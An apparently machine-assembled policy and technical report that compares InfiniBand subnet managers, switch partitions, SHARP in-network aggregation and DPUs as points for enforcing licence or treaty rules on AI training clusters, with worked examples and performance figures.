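# Network switches and InfiniBand subnet managers versus server adapters (DPUs) as points for enforcing rules on AI compute

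## How an AI cluster is connected, and what a rule-enforcer would want from its network

Companies train large AI models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of servers. Each server has several accelerators (the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic), and a fast network lets them all work on one model. Governments that want to limit or monitor such training have so far focused mainly on the accelerators. They could also enforce rules in the network, because accelerators that cannot exchange data quickly cannot train a large model together. They could do this in the fabric, which is the switches and cables that connect the servers, or in the adapter, which is the network card or chip that connects each server to the fabric. Few authors have compared the two as places for enforcement, and the choice between them depends a good deal on which traffic passes through each.

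### The path of one gradient

In each training step, an accelerator runs some of the training data through the model and computes a gradient, a list of numbers indicating how each of the model's parameters should change. In the simplest arrangement, many groups of accelerators hold identical copies of the model and work on different data. To keep the copies identical, the groups sum their gradients and each receives the total, an operation called all-reduce. Other ways of splitting the work send different data between servers, but along the same route.

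A piece of a gradient starts in the memory of an accelerator in server A and has to reach an accelerator in server B, across the hall. It first meets the scale-up network, the very fast links among accelerators in one server or rack. NVIDIA's version, NVLink, has its own switch chips. Accelerators that share a scale-up network usually add up their gradients there first, so that less data has to leave the server or rack. A standard server in NVIDIA's H100 generation joined eight accelerators with NVLink, and the company's later rack-scale systems join 72.

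An adapter then reads the partial sum directly from the accelerator's memory over the server's internal bus, bypassing the main processor, and sends it over the cable in packets. An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second over NVLink, but only 50 gigabytes a second through the 400 Gbit/s adapter that typically serves it.

The cable leads to a leaf switch, which serves a group of servers. If server B is connected to the same leaf, the leaf sends the packets directly to it. Otherwise, the leaf sends them up to a spine switch, which connects leaves, and the spine sends them down to B's leaf. The largest clusters add another tier above the spines. B's adapter receives the packets and writes the data into the receiving accelerator's memory. Everything between the two adapters is part of the scale-out network, which runs on Ethernet or on InfiniBand, a standard with roots in supercomputing.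 An InfiniBand network also needs a subnet manager, the software that discovers the network, assigns addresses to its ports and sets its routes.

The devices a gradient passes through therefore depend on how far it travels. Traffic between servers on the same leaf switch never reaches a spine switch, so a rule enforced only in the spines doesn't cover a group of servers under a single leaf. Traffic inside a scale-up network never reaches an adapter or a leaf, so neither can be used to monitor what 72 accelerators in a rack send each other over that network.

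Data centres carry other traffic besides gradients. Most clusters have four networks, though operators sometimes run two of them over shared switches.

| Network | What it joins | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Accelerators in one server or rack | Gradients and partial results, at the highest speeds |
| Scale-out | Servers and racks working on one job | Gradients and other data of distributed jobs |
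| Storage | Servers and the systems that hold files | Training data going in, saved copies of the model coming out |
| Front-end | Servers, operators and the outside world | Users' requests, management and outside traffic |

Gradients stay off the storage network only because of how the cluster is designed and wired. Storage links can be fast, so if a rule governed only the scale-out network, an operator could try to avoid it by sending gradients over the storage network.

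### Plain adapters, SuperNICs and DPUs

A plain adapter, or network interface card (NIC), moves packets under the control of the server's main operating system, the host. SuperNIC is NVIDIA's name for an adapter built for fast traffic between accelerators, with extra hardware to keep many simultaneous flows from congesting an Ethernet fabric. A data processing unit (DPU) is an adapter with its own processors, memory and operating system, so it can apply a policy separately from the host. For example, a cloud company can rent out a whole server, let the customer run anything on it, and still use the DPU to control which other machines that server can reach.

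The distinction between DPUs and SuperNICs is loose, and NVIDIA has sold its BlueField-3 hardware under both names. Where an adapter sits in the network matters more than what it is called. NVIDIA's reference designs generally put the DPU on the front-end and storage side and leave the scale-out traffic to SuperNICs or plain adapters, so the adapter best equipped to enforce a rule often doesn't carry the gradients.

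### Four things a rule might ask

A rule could require the network to admit only approved machines, so that an unregistered server gets no connection. It could also require the network to keep groups of machines apart, such as the accelerators of two licence-holders. Other rules could cap the flow of data between groups or require a record of traffic for later review. Commercial networks routinely control admission and separate machines to protect tenants from one another, but a rule would change who decides which machines are approved.

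The cap relies on a difference in network traffic between training a model and serving it to users. Servers training a model together must exchange gradients about as large as the model at every step, for weeks or months. When serving users, each group of accelerators that holds a copy of the model can work alone, sending and receiving little more than text.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose an interconnect limit based on this gap. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and an outside connection that can carry inference tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) but is too narrow for training gradients. They consider the idea especially promising because it probably requires only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, without inspection of the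 owner's code. However, they warn that distributed training could let several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out one large run together, and they expect progress in such methods to make many checks harder to defend against a determined cheat.

A rule-enforcer could record how a cluster's network is used or, more intrusively, the data it carries. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 enforcement and monitoring mechanisms, that cloud providers already log how accelerators are connected and how much bandwidth they use, for billing and fraud detection. In cooperative settings, classifiers that combine network and power readings with processor activity have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. According to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on jobs disguised as something else, and their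 accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers. To examine the data itself, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose network taps vetted by both sides in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The taps would intercept what accelerators send one another, so that an analyst could compare the traffic with the job the owner declared.

### Who is checking whom

Every such arrangement has a prover, which owns the hardware and claims to comply, and a verifier, which checks the claim. Under domestic regulation, the prover might be a cloud company and the verifier a government agency. Under a treaty, each state would be both prover and verifier, since states would verify each other.

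Baker and colleagues give the verifier two tasks: confirming that declared uses of large-scale compute comply with the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. A device in a known cluster's network can help with both tasks within that cluster. It can't help with hidden data centres, so proposals of this kind usually assume a separate way of tracking chips.

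How useful a network device is to a verifier also depends on the device's owner. A cooperative owner runs the device as asked, so the verifier worries about mistakes, intruders and the owner's customers. A secretly cheating owner wants to keep looking compliant, so it may alter firmware, falsify logs or lay undocumented cables, but only as far as it can without being detected. An openly defiant owner no longer tries to look compliant, and it physically possesses every switch, card and cable.

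Ansari instead sorts adversaries by resources, into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups and nation-states. These categories don't line up with the earlier ones, since a state can be cooperative and a mid-sized cloud company can cheat. Ansari concludes that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the seals and cameras nuclear inspectors use, rather than tamper-proof. That is a sensible standard against a secret cheat, who loses by being found out. When the defiance is open, a broken seal reveals nothing new. It may still matter, because Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation or as a sign of one. But the penalty would then have to come from outside the cluster, for instance through a halt to chip deliveries.

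### What makes a chokepoint

A point in the network is a chokepoint for a rule if the traffic the rule covers must pass through it, the owner would find it hard to replace, and someone other than the owner can rely on it.

The route gradients take through the network largely determines which devices meet the first condition. Data going from one server to another over the scale-out network must cross an adapter at each end and at least one leaf switch, and it may also cross a spine switch, depending on the distance. The second condition depends more on markets and skills than on wiring. Even a perfectly placed switch is a poor chokepoint if its owner can quickly replace it with an equivalent from another vendor.

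The third condition is easy to miss because network engineers normally design for the owner. A switch may block every unregistered server and still be useless to a verifier if the owner's administrator can edit the register. The DPU has a similar weakness. It separates policy from the host, which is what a cloud company wants when it rents the host to a stranger, but in most clusters the same company also controls the DPU. The third condition hardly matters when the owner is cooperative, but it may well be decisive for the other two kinds of owner.

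### Where policy stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the main American measures, in force or pending, set requirements for chips and servers. The Chip Security Act explicitly exempts switch chips.

U.S. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set up reporting on large computing clusters, which, as Ansari recounts, it defined as those with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 Gbit/s. It placed no duty on the network equipment itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of training compute alone, 10^25 operations. Ansari objects that these regimes rely on figures reported by developers or providers, with no independent technical means of checking them.

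The newest rule in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau, the US Commerce Department's export-control arm, wants to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad the chips they may not buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives such a company access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 rates at just under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or some 95 eight-accelerator servers. That is far more than one scale-up network can hold, so the servers would need a scale-out fabric to work as a single system.

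The rule takes networks into account in one respect, by adding up computing power across linked data centres. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), these include sites with digital links that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Connecting two sites can therefore put their combined computing power over the limit. The licence requirement still applies to the chips and servers, and the National Law Review describes records of customer checks as the evidence of compliance. For a rule about use, a log from the network fabric showing which accelerators worked together, and for whom, would be better evidence.

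The Chip Security Act, the measure in Congress closest to this subject, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been diverted. The May 2025 version, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), already defined the covered products by export-control classes for chips and computers. In June 2026, Representative Huizenga (2026) offered a longer text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It excludes network switch chips "whose dominant function is routing traffic", which probably also covers switches that do some arithmetic. It does not mention adapters. The listed classes are based on computing performance, so a typical adapter or DPU most likely falls outside them, though this is an inference from the wording.

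Other clauses narrow the June text further. It does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or geofencing, to demand physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to apply the rules to chips inside the United States. It lists on-site audits, attestations by trusted companies, and location checks that use timed signals to a known server, and it leaves room for other mechanisms. An adapter in a covered server could conceivably host such a location check, but its purpose would still be to find out where a chip is, which involves none of the four demands on a network.

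The act was not yet law at the start of December, because the annual defence bill that would carry it still had to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders had cleared it for that bill with two other measures, the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales and the Match Act on chipmaking tools, after what people familiar with the talks called minimal changes. A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority over chip rentals abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

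Voluntary action has also focused on processors. At the end of November, NVIDIA announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators) outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which, Eastland writes, can track the location of processors for government audits. NVIDIA could attach similar conditions to network equipment, since it also makes InfiniBand switches, SuperNICs and DPUs.

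## The case for the switch fabric: how a subnet manager admits and separates machines

Even two machines joined by a single InfiniBand cable need a subnet manager before the link comes up, according to Red Hat's *Configuring the Subnet Manager*. The manager keeps a map of every port and cable, and a port it hasn't configured can't carry ordinary traffic. The main argument for enforcing rules in the fabric is that an InfiniBand cluster already runs a program that determines which machines may connect and which may exchange data. Cloud companies use it to keep customers apart. An enforcer who could rely on that program would have to check one configuration instead of hundreds of servers.

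The idea of using a subnet manager for governance is mostly inferred from how the software works. Published proposals would limit how many chips can exchange data quickly, but differ on where to put the limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two versions: a fixed pod of chips with little bandwidth to the outside, and an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes limits in the surrounding infrastructure, such as slow cables or physically separate pods, from limits in the chip's own firmware or logic. Ansari notes that chips with such limits built in don't exist yet.

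Scher and Thiergart work out the infrastructure version in the most detail. They suggest networking equipment with a mechanical switch that gives a pod either a very slow outside connection (e.g. 1 Mbit/s) or a standard fast one (e.g. 400 Gbit/s). Inspectors and cameras would check the switch's position. Since the limit is in the networking equipment, owners could add it to chips already in use, and Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in less than two years. They acknowledge that a country leaving the treaty could remove the equipment just as easily.

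A subnet manager mostly permits or forbids connections, whereas the equipment Scher and Thiergart describe slows them down. NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties* lists a setting that forces switch ports to run at lower speeds, with a warning not to change it. But the slowest option is 2.5 Gbit/s per lane, at least 2,500 times the 1 Mbit/s in the proposal. The manager is therefore much better suited to controlling which machines may connect, or which groups must stay apart, than to capping the flow between groups.

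### How a port comes into service

When an operator first switches on an InfiniBand cluster, no port has an address and the switches have no instructions for forwarding packets. The subnet manager, which runs on a server or inside a switch, must discover the network before configuring it. NVIDIA requires one running manager for each subnet, the part of the network that shares a set of addresses. Other managers can stand by in case the running one fails.

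The manager begins at its own port and explores outwards with management packets, which use their own lane and don't need addresses. Each packet can instead carry a list of the exits to take, such as port 5 of the first switch and port 12 of the next. O'Reilly's *Scenario*, a textbook passage on this start-up phase, describes this method of probing the network. Each device replies with its type, its number of ports and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier stored in its flash memory. The manager continues this process, called a sweep, until it has followed every cable it can reach.

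The manager then assigns each adapter port and each switch a local identifier (LID), a short address valid only within the subnet. It also gives each switch a forwarding table that lists the exit port for every LID. If the table has no exit for a packet's destination, the switch discards the packet. A machine without a LID therefore can't receive ordinary traffic, even if its cable works.

Meanwhile, each port passes through four states:

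- **Down:** the port has no working physical link.
- **Initialize:** the link works, but it carries only management packets and the signals that regulate the flow of data.
- **Armed:** the manager has configured the port but hasn't yet opened it for data.
- **Active:** the port can send and receive ordinary traffic.

Misguided Engineering's *Fabric Initialization*, the source for the description of the Initialize state, is a set of anonymous notes, but troubleshooting guides support it. Advanced Clustering, which builds computing clusters, advises customers whose ports are stuck in this state to check that a subnet manager is running. The documentation for iPXE, a program that starts computers over a network, attributes the same fault to a missing management packet that would move the port to Armed. A subnet manager could therefore enforce a rule that admits only approved machines by withholding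 this packet from unapproved ones.

After start-up, the manager keeps looking for changes, and NVIDIA's version does a quick sweep every 10 seconds by default. A switch can also alert the manager when one of its ports changes state, which triggers a full rediscovery of the network. A newly connected server should appear on the map within seconds in a small network, though a full sweep takes longer in a large one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* argues that auditors need to know how a training cluster was configured and which devices it included. A saved history of these maps would provide much of that information.

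When a job starts, its processes need routes to one another. A process can request a path record, which contains the addresses and properties of a route, from the subnet administrator, a service that runs alongside the manager. Refusing these requests to block forbidden jobs would be easy to avoid, because the processes can exchange LIDs over the front-end network, as NVIDIA's widely used communication library NCCL normally does, and never send a path query. A rule has to rely on port states, forwarding tables and partitions to stop the packets themselves.

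### Partitions and where the hardware checks them

A partition is a group of ports that may exchange packets. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* compares it to a virtual LAN on Ethernet. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key, or P_Key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, allowing roughly 32,000 partitions, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member.

Two ports can communicate only if they belong to the same partition and at least one is a full member. Limited membership is useful for shared services. For example, an operator can make a storage server a full member and customers' servers limited members, so that each customer can reach the storage but not other customers' servers.

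The manager writes a table of permitted keys into each adapter port. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *How to configure Partition Key (PKey) to isolate different tenants' traffic*, one such table has room for 128 keys, so a single port can belong to many partitions. An application selects a table entry by position and the adapter inserts the corresponding key into the packet, so the application can't insert a key of its own choice.

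The hardware can check the key in two places. The receiving adapter discards any packet whose key doesn't match its own table. The leaf switch port next to a server can do the same for packets going to or from that server. This requires the manager to write the permitted keys into the switch port too, but NVIDIA's default is to enforce them there in both directions.

Checking keys at the switch port as well as at the adapter can limit the damage from a compromised adapter, provided that the switches and their manager are sound. If only the adapters checked keys, an owner could alter the firmware of the adapters in two groups so that they accepted each other's packets. If the leaf switch also checks them, it discards a forged packet however the adapter has been programmed.

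Under NVIDIA's guidance on network isolation, the company's fabric software assigns each cloud tenant's InfiniBand ports to partitions, so only hosts that share a partition can communicate over InfiniBand. Separate software manages NVLink partitions, so a rule that also required separation within a scale-up network would need settings in both systems.

The subnet manager does not separate machines until the operator defines partitions. NVIDIA's *Partitioning* explains that the software initially makes every adapter port a full member of one default partition. Any server in a newly installed fabric can therefore exchange packets with any other.

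### Protecting the settings

The partitions protect nothing if software other than the subnet manager can rewrite them. Someone with full control of a server may try to send false management packets, or start a second subnet manager to take over the network. NVIDIA documents several defences, most of which the operator has to turn on.

The main safeguard for a port's settings is the management key, or M_Key, a 64-bit value held by each port. A management packet that would change the settings must carry the right key. Otherwise, the port drops the packet and can alert the subnet manager. The key works as a password rather than as part of an encryption scheme, so anyone who obtains it can use it.

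The protection level determines what a port returns to a requester without the M_Key. At level 0, the port returns its settings, including the key, so this level is of little use against an attacker who can query the port. At level 1, it returns the settings with the key replaced by zero, and at level 2 it rejects the request.

An operator can use one M_Key for the whole subnet, but then a single leak exposes every port. NVIDIA also offers a separate key for each port, which NVIDIA's *Security Features* describes as a hash, a one-way calculation, of two inputs:

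M_Key for a port = hash(port GUID, configured key)

If the configured key is secret and random, learning one port's M_Key doesn't reveal the others. But someone who learned the configured key could calculate all of them, because GUIDs aren't secret. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix*, an older version of the manual, the software used 1 as the configured key unless the operator chose another, which would have made the M_Keys predictable to anyone who knew the hash function. The current software chooses a random value instead. It can also replace the keys periodically on devices that support this, and NVIDIA recommends doing so every 24 hours.

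Other defences guard against rival managers. Only one manager can control a subnet at a time. When two detect each other, the one with the higher priority takes over, or the one with the lower GUID if their priorities are equal. NVIDIA's manager already uses the highest priority, 15, but a rival could match it and win with a lower GUID. To prevent this, the operator can give legitimate managers a shared secret, the SM_Key, and list the GUIDs of devices allowed to run a manager. The active manager then ignores takeover requests from devices not on the list.

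Adapter firmware can also block a server from sending or receiving subnet-management packets. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* advises using this block, where relevant, on every server that doesn't run a subnet manager, so part of the fabric's defence runs on the adapters.

NVIDIA also has a stricter mode for path queries, the SA Enhanced Trust Model. A requester without the administrator's key must name both the source and the destination to request a list of paths, which makes it harder for a customer to map the whole cluster with queries. The mode does little to stop a forbidden training run, because the processes can exchange addresses without a query.

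The table compares the defaults in NVIDIA's current manuals with its advice for securing an InfiniBand network.

| Protection | Default | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Partition checks at switch ports | On, both directions | Keep partitions for each tenant |
| Membership of the default partition | Full for all adapter ports | Limited for all end nodes |
| M_Key | Off | On, with a random value |
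| Separate M_Key for each port | Off | On, at protection level 2 |
| SM_Key | Fixed value of 1 | Random value |
| List of permitted subnet managers | Off | On |
| Fixed list of permitted cables | Off | Optional extra layer |
| Stricter mode for path queries | Off | Optional extra layer |

These are the general defaults, and they may differ in the bare-metal cloud mode that NVIDIA added to its management software. For sites with several tenants, NVIDIA requires limited default membership and separate M_Keys in its setup instructions. A cloud company that follows these instructions will already have much of what a rule would need. A company that trains only its own models has less reason to turn these protections on, even though a rule on large training runs may be meant to cover that kind of company.

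### A licence for two groups of 512 accelerators

Suppose a licence allows a company to run two groups of 512 accelerators, A and B, on condition that the groups never work on the same job. The company has 128 servers, 64 per group, with eight accelerators each. Every accelerator has its own adapter port, so each group has 512 ports. Both groups share one InfiniBand fabric, which has a few spare ports on its leaf switches. The settings in this hypothetical case come from NVIDIA's manuals.

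The operator first makes every server port a limited member of the default partition. The ports can then exchange packets with the subnet manager, which is a full member, but not with each other. The operator next creates a partition for each group, with all 512 of its ports as full members. In simplified form, the configuration looks like this:

```
Default=0x7fff : ALL=limited, SELF=full ;
GroupA=0x101, defmember=full : [512 port GUIDs] ;
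GroupB=0x102, defmember=full : [512 port GUIDs] ;
```

"SELF" is the subnet manager's own port. In practice, each list of GUIDs would take at least three lines, because a line can hold only 4,096 characters. NVIDIA's management software, Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), generates the main partition file, merges the operator's additions into it, and triggers a full sweep. During the sweep, the subnet manager writes the new keys into the adapters and switches.

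The two partitions keep the groups apart, but the licence also requires control over which machines can join. The operator does this with a static topology file, which lists the permitted cables. Each line gives the GUID and port at both ends of a cable, the type of device and the required state of the link, according to NVIDIA's *OpenSM Static Topology Configuration REST API*. The file would have about 3,000 lines if as many cables run from the leaves to the spines as from the leaves to the servers, because NVIDIA's sample lists each cable between switches twice, once from each end. UFM can generate the file from the existing network, so the first version might approve a machine that was already there without permission. A verifier should therefore compare that version with the actual racks.

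The operator would also turn on separate M_Keys at level 2, set a random SM_Key and restrict which devices may run a subnet manager. The manager's configuration would then contain most of the licence's terms in a form that a verifier could read and compare with later versions.

#### An unlisted server

Suppose a technician plugs an unlisted server into the spare leaf ports. The physical links come up, the ports enter the Initialize state, and the leaf switches alert the manager, which starts a sweep. The next step depends on the settings.

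With NVIDIA's default settings, the subnet manager reads a new server's GUIDs, gives its ports addresses, adds them to the forwarding tables and activates them. The ports join the default partition as full members, so the new server can exchange gradients with every other server in that partition.

If the operator has set up the partitions but not the topology file, the ports still become active, but only as limited members of the default partition, and they don't belong to A or B. The server can communicate with the manager but can't send gradients to either group. Connecting ten unlisted servers wouldn't help the company, because limited members can't exchange packets with each other.

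With the topology file in use, the manager finds that the server's cable isn't on the list, notifies UFM and leaves the server unconfigured, so its ports have no LIDs and can't carry data. UFM can also produce a report comparing the file with the network, and NVIDIA's sample report has an entry for an added link. A verifier could require the company to keep these reports.

This protection stops working if the topology file is missing or empty, because the manager then goes back to configuring whatever it discovers. The partitions would still keep the new server away from A and B, but a licence should require an alarm if the file disappears. The whole procedure also assumes that the server reports its true GUID, which an owner could falsify.

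#### A job across both groups

Next, the company tries to train one model on all 1,024 accelerators. The processes start on all 128 servers and find each other over the front-end network, which the InfiniBand partitions don't affect. If a process in A requests a path to B from the subnet administrator, it should get none, because no partition allows the two ports to communicate. But the process may already have the LID it needs, so it tries to send data anyway.

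1. The adapter in A marks the packet with A's key. The nearby leaf switch accepts it, because the sending port really does belong to A.
2. The switches forward the packet towards B. Its destination is a valid LID, and the forwarding tables cover the whole subnet.
3. The leaf port next to the server in B finds that A's key isn't in its table and discards the packet. If the operator had turned off the checks at the switch, the adapter in B would discard it instead.

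A and B can't use the default partition to reach each other, because both ports are limited members. B's partition key isn't in the table on A's adapter, so an ordinary application can't select it. Altered firmware might forge the key, but the leaf switch connected to A would then discard the packet as it entered the fabric.

The job stalls at its first all-reduce across the two groups, while separate jobs inside A and B continue at full speed. InfiniBand devices can report such key violations to the manager, so the attempt may leave a record. Repeated violations between A and B would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove cheating, since an employee who accidentally requested servers from both groups would produce the same pattern.

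The separation covers only traffic that crosses this fabric from one group to the other. The licence would also have to stop the groups from passing gradients through shared storage.

Another gap is that the subnet manager counts adapter ports, not accelerators. If the company connected two accelerators to each adapter, group A could have 1,024 accelerators while the manager's map still showed 512 ports. The accelerators would share bandwidth, but they could still train together. A verifier would need another way to count them, such as inspecting the servers.

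The company could also merge the groups by editing the partition file and letting the manager apply the change, without anyone touching a cable. This is convenient if the licence changes, but it makes the separation harder to check from outside than the mechanical switch Scher and Thiergart propose, whose position a camera can record. The verifier could read the partition tables from the switches, but at M_Key level 2, the setting that best protects the fabric from intruders, its tools would need the keys.

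## Adding up gradients inside the switches: SHARP as a control point

Besides enforcing partitions, some InfiniBand switches can do part of a training job's arithmetic, using a system NVIDIA calls the Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP). A second management program decides which jobs can use it. SHARP could help enforce rules because a job has to request it, whereas a job can send ordinary packets within its partition without making a request.

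### All-reduce with four servers

Suppose four servers have each computed a gradient of four numbers, and each server needs the total of every column.

| Server | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

One common method, the ring, needs no help from the switches. A sends to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. The first column starts at A, which sends its 1 to B. B adds 4 and sends 5 to C, C adds 2 and sends 7 to D, and D adds 3 to get the total, 10. The other columns start at B, C and D and travel round the ring at the same time. After three steps, each server has one finished total. After three more steps passing the totals round, every server has all four and has sent six numbers.

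If the switches can add, each server sends its four numbers only once. Say A and B share a leaf switch, and C and D share another. The first leaf adds A's and B's numbers to get 5, 3, 1 and 3, and the second gets 5, 2, 6 and 3 from C and D. A spine switch adds these partial sums and sends the totals back to all four servers.

In general, for a gradient of M bytes and N servers, each server sends:

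- **Ring:** 2M(N − 1)/N bytes
- **Summing switches:** M bytes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same factor for the data each link in a ring must carry. With many servers, the ring figure approaches 2M, so the switches can save at most half of what each server sends. They also shorten the path, since a ring of 1,000 servers takes 1,998 steps, while a tree needs a few hops up and a few down. This matters most for short messages, where delay affects transfer time more than volume does.

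### How a job gets a tree

Aggregation nodes are the parts of the switches that do the adding. They pick out the packets that belong to a reduction, add their contents at full link speed and return the result to the servers, according to *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of computing inside networks.

According to NVIDIA, the aggregation manager finds the switches that can add up gradients, arranges their aggregation nodes into trees that suit the network's layout, assigns the trees to jobs on request and frees them when the jobs end. It gets its map of the network from the subnet manager. The two programs run together on a dedicated server, which NVIDIA doesn't allow to also serve as a compute node.

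The hardware limits how many jobs can use SHARP at once. NVIDIA's *General Information* distinguishes low-latency trees from streaming trees, which suit long messages such as gradients. A network of first-generation Quantum switches supports 63 streaming trees, and each switch can have only one active at a time. Quantum-2 supports 511, with one active tree per port. NVIDIA supports SHARP on only certain models of the newer Quantum-3 generation.

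The aggregation manager has its own password, the AM_Key, which protects its management messages much as the M_Key protects the subnet manager's. NVIDIA recommends setting it to a random value. Turning on the AM_Key also turns on a separate JobKey, which the software generates at random. The subnet manager can also require a key from any program that tries to register as the aggregation manager.

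The most relevant SHARP feature for rule enforcement is a reservation mode, which is off by default. NVIDIA's *SHARP Reservation* explains that in this mode a server can't start a SHARP job unless someone has first requested it through UFM. The administrator decides which tenants may use SHARP and can limit the number of trees or jobs for each.

### What a request reveals

A reservation lists a tenant's servers or the GUIDs of their ports, with a partition key and a resource limit. In the earlier example of a licence for two groups of 512 accelerators, the operator would make one reservation for each group, and neither group could get a tree that included the other's ports. Each SHARP job needs at least two adapters, and by default two jobs can't share one, so a group could run up to 256 SHARP jobs at once unless the administrator set a lower limit.

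The reservation shows only the maximum size of a job, since a tenant with 512 ports might run one large job or many small ones. The trees reveal more, because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool can list each tree's aggregation nodes and their children, and can collect SHARP traffic counters. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features* says that the software will eventually allocate trees only to particular jobs. By saving this information regularly, an enforcer could learn which ports worked together, for how long and roughly how much data they added up, whereas a partition table shows only which machines could have worked together.

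Still, a tree doesn't prove that a job is training, because serving a model split across several servers can also require all-reduce operations. Trees also miss some training traffic. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, servers exchange different data with one another, and the switches have nothing to add up in these exchanges.

A more serious gap is that the aggregation manager has records only of jobs that request a tree. A job that uses a ring sends ordinary packets instead, so a developer could hide a run from the manager by not using SHARP. The records would therefore be most useful when the owner is cooperative, for example a cloud company that wants to document which of its customers ran large jobs.

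### What a refusal costs

An enforcer could also refuse to grant a tree, but the job could then fall back on a ring. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, whose gradients at 2 bytes each come to 140 GB. If every server has one 400 Gbit/s link, it can send 50 GB a second. With many servers, one all-reduce takes about:

- **Ring:** 2 × 140 / 50 = 5.6 seconds
- **SHARP:** 140 / 50 = 2.8 seconds

At worst, a refusal therefore roughly doubles the time this operation takes. The effect on a whole training step is smaller, because the accelerators also spend time computing. If they compute for 20 seconds and none of the communication overlaps with that, the refusal lengthens the step from 22.8 to 25.6 seconds, or by 12%.

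Servers built for training usually have more than one link. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training with 504 GPUs, describes 63 servers with eight 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand ports each. With eight ports, the all-reduce in the example would take about 0.7 seconds with a ring and 0.35 seconds with SHARP, and refusing SHARP would lengthen the step by less than 2%. Training software can often hide this difference by sending some gradients while the accelerators are still computing others.

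The saving also depends on how the job splits its work. Many large jobs use fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which spreads the model's parameters over all the accelerators. FSDP uses the two halves of a ring all-reduce as separate operations: reduce-scatter, which leaves each server with one part of the total, and all-gather, which distributes the parts. A server has to send nearly M bytes in a reduce-scatter and receive nearly M bytes in an all-gather, whether or not the switches do the adding. Summing switches mainly help if the job runs both operations at once, so that reduce-scatter fills the outgoing half of each link while all-gather fills the incoming half.

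#### Measurements

*Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that resembles a refusal, though nobody was enforcing a rule. A Samsung SDS team fine-tuned a 33-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs in two servers joined by InfiniBand. They hadn't set up SHARP, and the aggregation manager granted a quota of zero, so a SHARP test program hung when it requested a group. The training ran anyway, and each GPU processed only about 1% fewer tokens per second than in a run on four GPUs in a single server.

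Kim and colleagues estimate that SHARP could have sped up the job by less than 1%, though they never ran the job with it. Two servers are also an unfavourable case for SHARP because, if each server first adds up its own gradients, the ring formula gives M when N is 2, the same as with summing switches. The researchers expect SHARP to be more valuable in larger clusters, where the delays of a long ring are harder to hide.

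In *EPIC*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2026) directly compared adding gradients in the switch with adding them on the servers, though they used their own Ethernet system instead of SHARP. They trained small models on eight GPUs in four servers, with a 100 Gbit/s adapter for each GPU and one programmable switch. The table shows the time per training iteration for each method, with NVIDIA's NCCL library doing the work on the servers.

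| Model | How the GPUs split the work | Switch adds | NCCL | Extra time with NCCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Large | By training data | 16.7 s | 16.9 s | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | By training data | 24.5 s | 24.8 s | 1% |
| GPT-3 Large | Within each layer | 28.3 s | 38.1 s | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Within each layer | 35.1 s | 46.1 s | 31% |

Losing the switch's help made almost no difference when the GPUs split the training data. It mattered much more when they split each layer (tensor parallelism), because they had to add up partial results within every layer before they could continue. Large clusters generally keep this traffic inside the scale-up network, where the InfiniBand aggregation manager has no role. NVIDIA's NVLink switches have their own version of SHARP, but the GPUs start those operations themselves, as *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference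 in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) explains.

Yuan and colleagues also simulated 128 GPUs training the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The job took 67% longer with a ring than with the best arrangement of summing switches when the GPUs had a scale-up network, and 85% longer when they did not. These are the strongest figures here for refusal as a sanction, but they come from a simulation, and even in these cases the job took less than twice as long.

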